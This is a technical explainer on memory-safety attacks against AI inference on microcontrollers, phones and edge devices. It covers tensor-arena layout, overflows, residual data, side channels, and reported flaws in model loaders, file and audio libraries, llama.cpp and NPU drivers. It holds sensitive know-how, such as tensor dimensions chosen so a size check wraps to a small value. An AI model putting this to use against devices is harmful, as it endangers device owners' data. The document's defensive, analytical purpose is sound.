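# Memory attacks on embedded AI systems: buffer overflows and information leakage across memory levels

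## Where weights, activations and inputs sit in an embedded device's memory

An embedded AI system is a microcontroller, phone or small edge computer that runs a trained model locally. Doorbells that detect people, earbuds that recognize a keyword and vibration sensors on factory machines work this way because sending the data to a server takes time, uses power and reduces privacy. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed during use. For each input, such as an image or a second of sound, every layer of the model computes intermediate results, called activations, and passes them to the next layer.

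Weights, activations and inputs share memory with the rest of the device's software, and memory attacks exploit this. A program that writes past the end of one block changes whatever lies next to it, and a program that reads too far exposes the contents of the next block. An observer may also learn about data without reading it, from the time or power the device uses to process it. The damage from a stray write depends heavily on layout, because what the overwritten bytes held at that moment determines whether the write has no effect, spoils one prediction or lets an attacker take over the device.

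### Three classes of device

A microcontroller puts a processor, flash storage and SRAM on one chip. SRAM is faster working memory that, unlike flash, loses its contents without power. *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026), a paper on a compiler that turns models into plain C code, gives 128–512 KB of SRAM and 512 KB–4 MB of flash as typical for the Arm Cortex-M4 and M7 processors. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) puts the bottom of the range at a few kilobytes of SRAM.

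Phones have far more memory than microcontrollers. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the Samsung Galaxy S24 with 8 GB, about 24,000 times the 340 KB of the microcontroller board in the same table. Recent phones also have an NPU (neural processing unit), a processor built to run neural networks. Edge computers with a GPU, such as Nvidia's Jetson boards, have memory similar to that of phones but often run Linux, and their processor and GPU share the same DRAM.

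| Class | Example | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32F746NG, the chip on the Discovery board | 340 KB SRAM | 1 MB flash |
| Phone with an NPU | Samsung Galaxy S24 | 8 GB DRAM | 512 GB flash |
| Edge computer with a GPU | Nvidia Jetson Orin modules | 4–64 GB DRAM | flash card or solid-state drive |

The classes differ in the number of memory levels as well as in memory size. *MicroNets* (Banbury, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a phone, which has several levels of on-chip cache and a large off-chip DRAM, with a microcontroller, which has flat memory and typically no DRAM. A cache automatically keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. A scratchpad does a similar job, but software or an accelerator controls it directly. Registers hold the few values in use at any instant. On a phone, one weight may therefore be in a flash file, DRAM,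 a cache and the NPU's scratchpad at the same time, and it can leak from any of them.

Memory is not completely flat on the larger microcontrollers. According to STMicroelectronics, the STM32F746 has a 4 KB data cache, a 4 KB instruction cache and 340 KB of RAM divided into three parts: 320 KB for general use (including 64 KB connected closely to the processor for urgent data), 16 KB for time-critical code, and 4 KB that keeps its contents in the lowest power modes. An NPU may also share SRAM with the main processor. According to ML Platform's documentation, the compiler for Arm's Ethos-U NPUs assumes by default that the Ethos-U55 shares its SRAM with the main processor's software, while the Ethos-U65 has SRAM to itself. When SRAM is shared, a faulty write by ordinary firmware can reach the NPU's activations.

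### One inference, step by step

A doorbell camera built on the Discovery board could run the person detector from *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a standard test suite for small devices. STMicroelectronics' *Discovery kit with STM32F746NG MCU* (2026) lists the same memory blocks and 1 MB of flash for this board. The detector is a MobileNetV1, a compact image network, at a quarter of its usual width. It classifies a 96×96 image as "person" or "no person" and occupies 325 KB.

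Most memory decisions come before any image arrives. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes the widely used open-source runtime of the same name (TFLM). Developers usually convert the model file into a C array and compile it into the firmware, which stores it in flash with the program. The application then gives TFLM one contiguous block of RAM, the tensor arena, for all its working buffers. At start-up, TFLM works out the size and lifetime of every buffer and assigns each one an offset in the arena. It allocates nothing afterwards, which keeps memory fragmentation from causing a long-running device to fail. *TinySeg* (2024) notes that if the plan exceeds the arena, TFLM returns an out-of-memory error and the model does not run. This check happens once, at loading, and compares planned sizes without monitoring the individual writes that follow.

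The image then reaches RAM without the processor's help. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to digital camera interface (DCMI) for STM32 MCUs* describes how the chip's camera interface packs incoming bytes into 32-bit words. Each full word triggers a request to the direct memory access (DMA) controller, a circuit that moves data between peripherals and memory. According to the chapter *Digital camera interface (DCMI)* in the chip's reference manual, the DMA controller manages the image buffer, not the camera interface. The firmware's DMA settings therefore determine where a frame ends in memory, regardless of the buffer size the programmer intended.

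The interface delivers uncompressed colour at two bytes a pixel, so a 96×96 crop takes 18,432 bytes. The model needs three bytes a pixel, so the firmware expands the crop to 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 bytes as it fills the model's input buffer. RAM now holds two copies of the picture, only one of them in the arena. (An uncropped 320×240 frame would take 153,600 bytes, nearly half of the main SRAM.) Some designs avoid the duplicate. Ngo's compiler lets the caller write sensor data straight into the arena. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) configured DMA on three commercial boards to fill the network's input buffer directly. That saves memory, but it also means the DMA hardware writes into the same block that holds the rest of the model's working data.

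*Pex* (2022) describes a cycle that most microcontroller runtimes repeat for each layer. The runtime reserves an output buffer in SRAM, runs the layer on inputs from SRAM and weights from flash, and marks the input buffer as available if no later layer needs it. TFLM doesn't reserve or release buffers as the layers run, because the plan already fixed every offset. A buffer is "released" only in the sense that the plan gives its bytes to a later tensor (an array of numbers that a layer reads or writes), and nothing erases the old contents.

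Some devices copy weights into RAM instead of reading them in place. OpenMV, a maker of small programmable cameras, supports both methods on one product. A model in the camera's read-only `/rom` file system runs directly from flash, while a model on the SD card is loaded into RAM, according to OpenMV's *ROMFS*. Copying makes microcontrollers only slightly faster; Banbury and colleagues measured an improvement of about 1%. The Discovery board's microcontroller could not hold a complete copy in its own RAM, since the 325 KB model and its arena together exceed 340 KB. The copy would have to go into external memory, which the chip can also address.

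### Which buffers live together

TFLM's planner sorts the buffers from largest to smallest and puts each into the first gap not occupied by a buffer with an overlapping lifetime. The table shows the result of applying that rule by hand to the detector's first four layers, with buffers of equal size placed in the order the layers create them. It leaves out alignment and the extra scratch space that some layers need.

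| Buffer | Shape | Bytes | In use during | Position in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 96×96×3 | 27,648 | layer 1 | 0–27,647 |
| Layer 1 output | 48×48×8 | 18,432 | layers 1–2 | 27,648–46,079 |
| Layer 2 output | 48×48×8 | 18,432 | layers 2–3 | 46,080–64,511 |
| Layer 3 output | 48×48×16 | 36,864 | layers 3–4 | 0–36,863 |
| Layer 4 output | 24×24×16 | 9,216 | layers 4–5 | 36,864–46,079 |

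Reusing memory reduces the space needed for the five buffers from 110,592 bytes to 64,512. Demand peaks at layer 3, whose 18,432-byte input and 36,864-byte output must be in memory together, taking 55,296 bytes. The remaining 9,216 bytes are overhead from a simple packing rule. An engine that writes layer 2's output over its input, as te-comp does for this type of layer, reduces the total to 55,296 bytes.

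The arena holds more than activations. According to the TensorFlow project's documentation, it has a head at the lowest addresses, which contains the buffers in the table, a temporary section in the middle, and a tail that grows down from the highest address. The tail holds data that must last as long as the interpreter. It has a small record for each tensor, with the tensor's data type, dimensions and a pointer to its buffer, and a record for each layer that identifies the code to run. In the documentation's sample output, the tail takes 1,824 of 9,568 bytes. Banbury and colleagues found 34 KB of such persistent data in a keyword-spotting model.

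A generous arena leaves unused space between the activations and these pointers, but good engineering practice favours tight arenas, which do not. OpenMV's cameras build a temporary interpreter to measure how much memory a model needs and then allocate that amount plus a small margin, according to OpenMV's *TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers*. The memory just outside the arena holds whatever the build tools put there, such as the camera's frame buffer, network packets or perhaps a cryptographic key.

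### How long each kind of data survives

Weights in flash survive power cuts and last for years, until someone updates the firmware. A copy in RAM lasts as long as the program keeps it. The pointers in the tail last as long as the interpreter, which on a doorbell is usually until the next restart.

Activations and inputs can remain in memory long after their planned lifetimes end. In the worked example, layer 3 overwrites the arena's copy of the image within the same inference, but the frame buffer's copy remains until DMA delivers another picture. Layer 2's 18,432-byte output also remains until layer 2 runs again, because layer 4 and all the smaller layers after it fit below byte 46,080. That may be hours later if the doorbell wakes only on movement. The output is a 48×48 grid with eight values at each point, and because it is only two layers away from the picture, it probably preserves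 much of the picture's outline.

Freeing memory does not erase its contents. *MicroFlow* (2024) criticises TFLM for keeping its arena allocated throughout, and presents an engine that puts everything on the stack, the region that holds functions' local variables, so that its memory use falls to zero after each inference. This makes more memory available but does not keep the data secret, because returning stack space only moves a pointer and the bytes remain until another function happens to overwrite them.

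Some models deliberately keep activations from one run to the next, which TFLM supports through variable tensors. Language models need to keep much more of this data. Ngo ran an 8.3-million-parameter text generator on a Cortex-M7 in 249 KB of SRAM, at about one token (a word or piece of a word) per second. The generator caches results computed from earlier tokens, so its intermediate results include data derived from everything the user has typed in the session.

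### The flaws, in terms of the arena

A buffer overflow is a write that runs past the end of the memory set aside for the data. If the firmware accepts a 100×100 image where the plan allows for 96×96, the image takes 30,000 bytes and the last 2,352 spill into the space for layer 1's output. The spill has no visible effect, because layer 1 has not run yet and will overwrite it. If the same bytes arrive while layer 2 is reading that space, they corrupt the prediction. A 160×160 image takes 76,800 bytes, which runs 12,288 bytes past the last activation and, in a tight arena, reaches the pointers stored in the tail. A corrupted pointer can send later reads and writes to other parts of memory, and a corrupted record of which code to run can, in the worst case, give an attacker control of the processor.

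In an over-read, a program reads past the end of a buffer and exposes the data stored after it. For example, if a diagnostic routine should send a 27,648-byte input image to a maintenance server but sends 30,000 bytes, the extra 2,352 bytes are activations from the previous inference.

Integer overflow often comes before both. It occurs when a result is too large for its variable and wraps round to a smaller number. A 16-bit variable holds values up to 65,535, so the 76,800 bytes of the 160×160 image would come out as 11,264. The program would reserve 11,264 bytes, or accept the image as small enough, and then write all 76,800. Runtimes generally use wider variables, but those can wrap too. In 32 bits, 65,536 × 65,536 comes out as zero. A model file can contain any dimensions its author chose, including ones this large, which no camera frame would have.

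Use after free means that a program keeps using memory it has released. TFLM's planner never frees memory in the usual sense, but reusing memory causes the same mistake. Suppose an application keeps a pointer to the input image so that it can draw a box around the person after inference. By then, that address holds the outputs of later layers. If the application writes there during inference, it alters live activations. The classic form occurs when the arena is allocated from the heap and freed when the program unloads the model, but the program still holds a pointer to it.

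Residual data is data left in memory after the program that used it has finished, such as the layer 2 output above. It matters more when models share an arena. David and colleagues describe how TFLM saves space by letting several models that never run at the same time use one activation area, with separate persistent records for each. A voice model that starts after the person detector uses memory that still holds whatever the detector left, so an over-read in the voice model could disclose part of a picture.

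A side channel leaks information through the effects of a computation rather than its stored values. Layer 2 writes 18,432 bytes, layer 3 writes 36,864 and layer 4 writes 9,216. An attacker who can measure only the volume of memory traffic, or the time and power each layer takes, can infer the shape of the network from that pattern. Checks on buffer sizes don't prevent this, because every read and write stays in bounds.

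### One address space, with fixed addresses

On a phone or edge computer, every program uses virtual addresses, which a memory management unit translates to physical ones using tables that the operating system maintains. An application ordinarily has no address that maps to another's private memory, and writing to an address without a translation stops the program. The operating system can also place a program's parts at random addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker who wants to overwrite a particular pointer has to find it first.

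Many microcontrollers have no virtual memory. David and colleagues list it, along with dynamic allocation and the operating system itself, among the features that embedded platforms omit to save resources. The translation hardware takes chip area and power, its tables take RAM, and looking up translations makes timing less predictable. Virtual memory has little benefit for a chip that runs one fixed program in a few hundred kilobytes. Without it, the camera driver, the network code and the model all use physical addresses in a single space, so a stray write by one can overwrite another's data. The STM32F746 does include a memory protection unit, which can block access to chosen regions without translating addresses, but the firmware has to set it up.

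Address randomisation is missing for a related reason. The linker, the tool that assembles the final program, fixes the position of each global buffer at build time. Ambiq's *Memory Placement*, a chip maker's guide, tells developers to check the linker's map file to confirm where the model and the tensor arena ended up. Every doorbell with the same firmware has the same map. Randomisation would also have little room to work with. In 320 KB of SRAM, a 64,512-byte arena aligned to 16 bytes has about 16,000 possible starting positions, or 14 bits of uncertainty, and fewer once other data takes up space. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, call TensorFlow Lite "a deterministic target" because of its static memory planning. They are discussing electromagnetic fault injection, in which a pulse disturbs the chip, but predictable positions help an attacker aim an out-of-bounds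 write just as much.

### Weights in flash and weights in RAM

The fixed layout has one advantage for integrity. A processor can change SRAM with an ordinary store instruction, but it cannot change flash that way. According to the reference manual's chapter *Embedded Flash memory (FLASH)*, one of the STM32F746's two data paths to flash does not support writes. The other supports them for programming, which takes several steps. RTEMS's copy of the manufacturer's driver for the related STM32H7 family has separate functions to unlock the flash interface and to erase a sector or a bank. An overflow that runs through SRAM performs none of these steps, so it leaves weights in flash unchanged.

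A copy in RAM has no such barrier. When an OpenMV camera loads a model from the SD card, the weights sit in ordinary writable memory for as long as the program refers to the model, as OpenMV's *Building a ROMFS image* notes. An overflow that corrupts the weights affects every later inference until the program reloads the file, while corrupted activations usually spoil a single result. Phones and edge computers also work from copies in DRAM, but their operating systems can mark those pages as read-only if the software asks.

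Flash gives only limited protection. An attacker who can already run code on the chip can call the unlock and erase functions, unless the manufacturer has enabled write protection. STMicroelectronics' *STM32F7 Security Memories Protections* presents that feature mainly as a guard against accidental erasure during an update. The runtime also finds the weights through pointers in records at the arena's tail, which is in RAM. An overflow that alters one of these pointers makes the runtime calculate with different numbers, even though the weights in flash are unchanged.

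### Where an attacker can stand

The same flaw can be out of reach for one attacker and easy for another. Four positions matter most.

David and colleagues chose an interpreter partly so that developers could update models in the field by replacing one file or memory area, but an attacker can use the same route to supply a malicious model file. The model file determines which operations run and how large each tensor is. It can also include a memory plan, a list of arena offsets that TFLM's planner treats as fixed, so whoever writes the file can influence where activations go. Memory safety then depends on how carefully the model loader, the code that reads the file and sets up its buffers, checks these sizes and offsets.

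Supplying inputs gives an attacker less control, and how much less depends on the channel. Someone standing in front of the doorbell can influence pixel values but not the number of pixels. A sender of network packets or compressed images can also choose the length, and the STM32 camera interface sets no limit on the size of JPEG input. Someone with access to the wiring can bypass the lens. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who injects digital signals where the sensor connects and sees only outward behaviour, such as a "detect" pin switching on.

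A third kind of attacker runs another program on the same device. On a phone, this might be an ordinary app. Virtual memory separates it from the model, but the two share caches, DRAM and perhaps the NPU. On a microcontroller, the nearest equivalent is a compromised library or task in the same firmware, which can read the arena directly if there is no memory protection.

Finally, the attacker may hold the device. The 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues assumes that attackers can reach small devices either physically or over a network, since many such devices hang on outside walls or sit in unattended plants. Physical possession gives access to the debug port, the power supply and, on boards with external memory, the wires between chips. Read protection on the STM32F7 is meant to stop people from dumping the firmware through an external connection. If it fails or nobody switched it on,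 someone who buys a single doorbell learns the weights and memory addresses of every unit with the same firmware, and can use them to prepare remote attacks on the others.

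## Reported flaws in model loaders, input code and accelerator drivers

Researchers have reported flaws at every point where outside data enters an embedded AI system: in model loaders, in the code that reads memory cards and sensor files, and in the software that passes work to an NPU. Most of these flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A typical entry describes the product, the kind of mistake and the versions affected in a few sentences, often with a severity score from 0 to 10. Few entries describe an attack on a real product, and they are useful mainly as case studies. Most of the flaws exist because programmers assumed something about a number in a file without checking it.

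### Model loaders

TensorFlow Lite, the larger relative of TFLM, is Google's runtime for phones and small computers. In February 2022 its maintainers disclosed two flaws that an attacker could trigger with a malicious model file. The first was in the code that converts sparse tensors to dense ones, according to *CVE-2022-23560* (2022), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A sparse tensor saves space by listing only its non-zero values and their positions. To convert it, the runtime sets aside a full-sized array and copies each value into place. The code did not properly validate the file's contents, so a malicious model could cause limited reads and writes outside the array.

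MITRE's *Out of bounds write in TFLite* (2022) describes the second flaw, an out-of-bounds write that could change the linked list the memory allocator relies on. A general-purpose allocator often tracks free memory by storing, in each free block, the address of the next one. Someone who changes one of those addresses can influence which memory the program receives at a later request, and so where it writes next. MITRE describes the result as an arbitrary write "under certain conditions", so a mistake in one array could allow changes almost anywhere in the program's writable memory. The maintainers fixed both flaws in TensorFlow 2.8.0 and in updates to three older versions.

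TFLM allocates nothing after start-up, so this escalation has no exact counterpart in the doorbell. The nearest equivalent is an overflow that reaches the pointers in the arena's tail. TFLM appears to have no CVE of its own, but that is weak evidence of safety. It reads the same model format as TensorFlow Lite. Developers usually compile the model into the firmware, where an outsider can't supply the file, so a researcher who noticed a missing check might not count it as a vulnerability.

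ExecuTorch, the on-device runtime of the PyTorch family, has a much longer record. Six CVE numbers from 2025 concern the way it loads models:

- In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30404* (2025), an integer overflow makes allocations overlap, so writing one object can change another.
- In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025), an integer overflow makes memory regions smaller than the runtime expects.
- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-332* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, covers CVE-2025-30405, in which the loader places objects outside the memory allocated for them.
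- NVD's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025), in the US government's vulnerability database, records a heap buffer overflow.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54950* (2025) records an out-of-bounds access that can crash the runtime.
- GCVE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) puts a whole group of related buffer overflows under one number.

The first of these resembles the arena's normal reuse of memory, except that both objects may still be in use.

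Meta, which develops ExecuTorch, fixed each flaw with a separate code change. OSV's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) shows that the fix for the group of overflows changed `parseTensor`, the function that builds a tensor from its description in the model file. Within six months, auditors found another overflow on the same code path.

*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) describes an audit of ExecuTorch by the security firm Trail of Bits in January and February 2026. In nine engineer-weeks, the team found 42 flaws, including eight high-severity ones. Missing or weak data validation accounted for 32 of the 42.

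In one of the eight, ExecuTorch calculated a tensor's size in bytes by multiplying the number of elements by the size of each element, without checking that the result fitted in its 64-bit variable. With certain dimensions the result wrapped round to zero, so the bounds check passed and the runtime returned a valid pointer. The operation that filled the tensor used the element count, which had not wrapped, and wrote past the end of the buffer until the program crashed. The auditors confirmed this with their own model file and judged that a more carefully built file might run an attacker's code.

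Other findings, unrelated to large numbers, included a reversed comparison that let buffers that were too small pass the check. Another flaw let an instruction in the model file write zeros at an unchecked position. A third let a running model modify tensor data inside the loaded model file, which could corrupt memory. When building the runtime, developers could disable ExecuTorch's general check on the structure of model files. The component that uses XNNPACK, a library for fast inference on ordinary processors, skipped that kind of check.

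By June 2026 ExecuTorch's maintainers had fixed 37 of the 42 flaws and partly fixed three. Two low-severity flaws remained open: an endless loop in XNNPACK itself, and a missing limit on the number of dimensions, for which the team could not settle on a reasonable maximum. Despite one of the partial fixes, a model file can still request enough memory to crash the runtime, which matters on small devices. OSTIF, the open-source security fund that commissioned the audit, advises users to update to the latest release.

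Cygan and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to load models from untrusted sources until validation improves significantly. They expect that more high-severity flaws remain. This is supported by the fact that a fairly simple fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, found 23 of the 42 flaws. They also suggest writing the next generation of the library in a memory-safe language such as Rust.

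The risk depends heavily on where the model comes from. The audit gave a low severity rating to a flaw in the loader that reads models from a block of memory. That loader added an offset to a size and compared the sum with the length of the block. If the sum wrapped around, the loader could return a pointer outside the block, and the model's outputs might reveal the data read from there. The auditors assumed that the flaw would be hard to exploit, because embedded devices typically have the model built into their firmware or load it from trusted storage. ExecuTorch's examples for the Raspberry Pi Pico 2 and Arm's Ethos-U work this way. The assumption fails for a product that downloads new models without verifying who signed them.

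### The size calculation in Arm NN and Samsung ONE

Tenable's *CVE-2026-42627* (2026) describes a similar mistake in Arm NN, Arm's inference engine. The engine multiplied a tensor's dimensions in 32-bit arithmetic without checking for overflow. A tensor of 65,536 × 65,537 elements illustrates the effect:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| True number of elements | 4,295,032,832 |
| Number of different values a 32-bit variable can hold | 4,294,967,296 |
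| Number of elements the variable records | 65,536 |
| True size at four bytes an element | about 17.2 GB |
| Size calculated from the recorded number | 262,144 bytes |

A file with 262,144 bytes of data for this tensor would pass the size check. The second dimension is 65,537 because 65,536 × 65,536 comes out as zero, as the earlier example showed, and a loader might reject an empty tensor. The extra one makes the computed count 65,536, which looks ordinary. Limits on each dimension may not help, because both dimensions are plausible on their own and only their product is far too large.

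Arm NN can read past the end of a heap buffer while preparing a model to run. Tenable's entry describes a local attack whose only effect is a crash, with no loss of confidentiality. The confidentiality rating seems reasonable, because an over-read discloses data only if the extra bytes end up somewhere the attacker can see, and here they enter an internal step that works out the shapes of later layers. The entry covers versions up to 27 March 2026 and lists no fixed version.

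According to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-40448*, an integer overflow in the size calculation of Samsung's ONE (On-device Neural Engine) could cause it to allocate too little memory for large tensors. This is potentially worse than Arm NN's over-read, because writing a full-sized result to an undersized buffer would overwrite the memory after it. The entry calls the overflow only "potential" and does not describe a working attack. Samsung fixed the flaw in version 1.30.0.

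### Files, memory cards and sound

It is hard for an attacker to replace a doorbell's model if the manufacturer controls updates. Supplying data for the model to process is usually easier, and the code that receives this data also has flaws.

Cygan and colleagues found two flaws in ExecuTorch's helper code. A function that prepares inputs copied single values, such as a true-or-false flag, into fixed-size variables on the stack, but it copied as many bytes as the input contained. A flag occupies one byte, so a longer input overwrote neighbouring memory. The other function, which loaded audio from WAV files, used the length in the file's header without checking it against the data present, so it could read past the end of the data. The maintainers have fixed both.

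Many embedded products read memory cards with FatFs, a compact library by a developer known as ChaN. On 1 July 2026 the security company runZero published seven flaws in FatFs, then withdrew one after a company that uses the library disputed it. runZero's *Six FatFs bugs, one very large blast radius* describes the remaining six.

| CVE number | Mistake | Possible result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
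| CVE-2026-6682 | A size calculation wraps when the device opens a FAT32 volume | False file sizes, then an overflow in the application | 7.6 |
| CVE-2026-6687 | The code does not properly limit the length of an exFAT volume label | Overflow of the application's label buffer, often on the stack | 7.6 |
| CVE-2026-6688 | Long file names exceed the buffers that applications provide | Overflow in the application | 7.6 |
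| CVE-2026-6683 | A malformed exFAT volume causes a division by zero | Crash, possibly a disabled device if it happens during an update | 4.6 |
| CVE-2026-6686 | Extending a file past its end exposes storage that nobody has erased | Disclosure of deleted data | 4.6 |
| CVE-2026-6684 | Versions before R0.16 accept an excessive number of partition entries | Device hangs when it opens the card | 4.6 |

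The first flaw, an integer overflow in FatFs, does little damage unless the application also makes a mistake. A FAT32 volume records the size of its file table and the number of copies it holds, and FatFs multiplies the two to find where the files begin. runZero's *FatFS FAT32 integer overflow in mount_volume()* reports that the result can wrap, in which case FatFs looks in the wrong part of the card and reads file details that an attacker placed there, including each file's size. Many applications get the size from FatFs, assume it is correct, and read that many bytes into a fixed-length buffer, which a false size can overflow.

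The same pattern could affect the doorbell's arena if the firmware loaded a stored test image from a card straight into the model's 27,648-byte input buffer, using the file size FatFs returns as the number of bytes to read. A false size of 76,800 bytes would then have the same effect as the 160×160 image described earlier. Limiting each read to the size of the buffer would prevent this overflow.

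An attacker must insert or replace a card, or supply an update that the device opens as a disk image before fully verifying it. Anyone who can reach a doorbell with an outdoor card slot can insert or replace its card. The affected software includes STMicroelectronics' STM32Cube middleware, Espressif's development framework, the Zephyr operating system and MicroPython. OpenMV's cameras run MicroPython and can load models from an SD card, so they are an obvious product to check. However, runZero does not name them, and many manufacturers modify their own copies of FatFs.

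Those modified copies also slow repairs. runZero contacted ChaN in April 2026 and received no answer. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, tried three times in Japanese and got no answer either. A major company that uses the library replied but was unwilling to receive the full details. runZero mentions a fix from ChaN only for the partition flaw, so device makers have to find and repair the others in their own firmware.

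Deleted data can leak from storage much as residual data can leak from the arena. When an application extends a file by seeking past its end, FatFs assigns more space on the card without clearing the old contents. If a camera had deleted a picture from that space, part of the picture could become readable through the extended file. A check on buffer sizes would not detect this because no write goes out of bounds.

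Audio models usually convert sound to frequencies with a Fourier transform before inference, and KissFFT is a small library that does this. GCVE's *KissFFT Integer Overflow Heap Buffer Overflow via kiss_fftndr_alloc()* (2026) describes another error in multiplying dimensions. The library calculated the size of a buffer in 32-bit arithmetic and converted the result to a wider type only afterwards, when it might already have wrapped around. The buffer could then be too small for the data, and the transform would write past its end. The project has fixed the flaw.

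This flaw probably has little effect on keyword spotters. The faulty function, `kiss_fftndr_alloc`, prepares multidimensional transforms, while an audio front end normally transforms one short stretch of sound at a time, which takes only one dimension. A product can therefore contain the library without ever running the faulty line. The firmware also usually fixes the length of each stretch in advance, so someone who plays a sound to the device can change the sample values but not the dimensions. GCVE's entry lists no audio product. A device would be more exposed if a file or network message could set the dimensions of a larger transform.

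### Language models on phones

Phones and edge computers can also run language models, often with the open-source engine llama.cpp. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, August 2026) reported ten flaws in llama.cpp. The flaw most relevant to phones, CVE-2026-70640, comes from sample code that shows Android developers how to connect an app to the engine. Dozens of projects copied this sample code.

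The sample kept one shared pointer to the inference context, the object that holds the model's working state. Android apps generate text on a background thread so that the screen stays responsive, while the main thread handles taps and navigation. If the user closes the chat during a reply, the main thread can free the context while the background thread is still using it, which is a use-after-free bug. The sample had a lock to keep the two threads from interfering, but the lock did not cover this case.

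To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to influence what the app processes, and the user or the app has to free the context at the wrong moment. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated that data in the freed space could let an attacker run code with the app's privileges. That code could read the app's private files, including any stored conversations, but Android would still separate it from other apps. The project removed the sample in December 2025. Tokarev and Itach consider the flaw only partly fixed, because the native code in the replacement still has no lock, and apps that copied the old version need to replace it themselves.

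Some of the other flaws could affect an edge computer that serves a model to a home or factory. The server that comes with llama.cpp can unload an idle model to save memory, and may do so while still handling a request. An attacker can reach this flaw over the network, but only if the operator has enabled idle unloading. Another flaw is an overflow in the code that restores a saved session. The session contains cached results from earlier tokens, so an application that accepts saved sessions from strangers takes much the same risk as one that accepts their models. Five of the ten flaws, including this overflow, remained unpatched on 1 June 2026. Tokarev and Itach have published their own patches.

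### Accelerator drivers and firmware

An app on a phone normally passes the model and its buffers to a driver instead of controlling the NPU directly. The driver, which is usually part of the operating system's kernel, makes the buffers accessible to the NPU and sends a command to the firmware, a program that runs on the NPU. The NPU then reads and writes memory by DMA. A size or offset from a model file may therefore pass through the runtime, the driver and the firmware, and each of them has to check it or rely on an earlier check.

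A driver flaw exposes more than the model because the kernel maintains the tables that separate one app's memory from another's. An attacker who can write to kernel memory may be able to change those tables or give an ordinary program higher privileges, and then read another app's messages, photographs or passwords. Even an attacker with no interest in AI may target an NPU driver, because it is privileged code that accepts complicated requests from less privileged programs.

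The driver also decides which memory the NPU can use. Many phones have an IOMMU, a circuit that checks memory accesses by accelerators and other devices, much as the memory management unit checks the processor's. Its protection depends on tables that the operating system and its drivers fill in. If the driver enters too large a region, the NPU may be able to reach another program's data even though the processor's memory protection is working. On a microcontroller without memory protection, a driver flaw gives an attacker much less additional access, because an overflow in the runtime can already reach the whole address space.

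Security researchers have studied accelerator drivers since at least 2020, when Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, published work on Samsung's NPU driver. Man Yue Mo published work on Qualcomm's NPU driver in 2021, and Mohamed Ghannam on the Apple Neural Engine driver in 2022.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) describes a flaw in the firmware of the Edge TPU, the accelerator in Google's Pixel phones. An integer overflow in the code that handles the `ExecuteGraph` command can cause an out-of-bounds write. The command's name suggests that it starts a model's computation, so the accelerator's own working memory is probably the first at risk. Google fixed the flaw in the Pixel update of 5 June 2026, according to OSV's *PUB-A-494623587* (2026).

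To exploit the firmware flaw, an attacker must already have root privileges, which give a program broad control over Android. An ordinary app would first have to exploit another flaw to get them. The firmware flaw could still be useful as a second step, because the firmware runs on a separate processor that Android's kernel does not directly supervise, and it may have access to data from every app that uses the accelerator. The attacker's gain would depend on the IOMMU and on other protections that the public entry does not describe.

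There is less public evidence about this layer than about runtimes. Cygan and colleagues did not examine in depth the components that connect ExecuTorch to accelerators from Arm, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung, or to Apple's Core ML software. Outsiders often cannot read the source code of NPU firmware, which makes flaws harder to find, so the shortage of evidence is little reason to assume that there are fewer of them.

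### High severity scores and little known exploitation

Severity scores for these flaws vary widely, partly because the people who assign them imagine different attackers.

| Flaw | Score | Attacker that the score assumes | Recorded exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite, CVE-2022-23561 | 8.8 | On the network, with low privileges | None, April 2025 |
| ExecuTorch, CVE-2025-54951 | 9.8 | On the network, with no privileges and no help from a user | None, August 2025 |
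| Arm NN, CVE-2026-42627 | 6.2 | Already on the device, with no privileges | No entry |
| KissFFT, CVE-2026-41445 | 8.8 | On the network, with an action by a user | None, April 2026 |
| FatFs, CVE-2026-6682 | 7.6 | In physical contact with the device | Demonstration exploit, July 2026 |
| Edge TPU, CVE-2026-0150 | 7.8 | Already on the device, with low privileges | None, June 2026 |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses the category "None" for flaws with no known attacks and no public demonstration of how to exploit them. The FatFs rating is runZero's own estimate.

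Most entries include a base score calculated from eight factors, such as the attacker's location, the privileges required and the effect on confidentiality. The score does not measure how likely an attack is. Meta published its entry for CVE-2025-54951 without a score, and CISA added a 9.8 five days later, assuming that an attacker can deliver a malicious model over a network and that the device will load it without user action. Some products may work that way, but a doorbell with its model in the firmware does not. If the attacker needs local access and a user has to open the file, the same formula gives 7.8.

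Two published severity scores for the same ExecuTorch flaw, CVE-2025-54952, differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how an attack would happen. INCIBE's entry gives 9.8, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026), which has the same description and names the same fix, gives 5.9. The lower score is based on an attack that requires local access and some user involvement, and it also reflects the lack of any reported exploit. Both scores rate the potential damage to the device as high. They are not strictly comparable, because OSV uses a newer version of the scoring formula.

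Google describes the Edge TPU flaw as requiring root privileges, but its severity score of 7.8 assumes the attacker has only low privileges. Changing the required privileges to high lowers the score to 6.7.

Forecasts also suggest that attacks on these libraries are unlikely in the short term. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In October 2026, GCVE's entries listed EPSS estimates of about 0.7% for CVE-2025-54951 and 0.5% for the KissFFT flaw. The first figure is close to the middle of the range for all catalogued flaws, even though CVE-2025-54951 has a severity score of 9.8.

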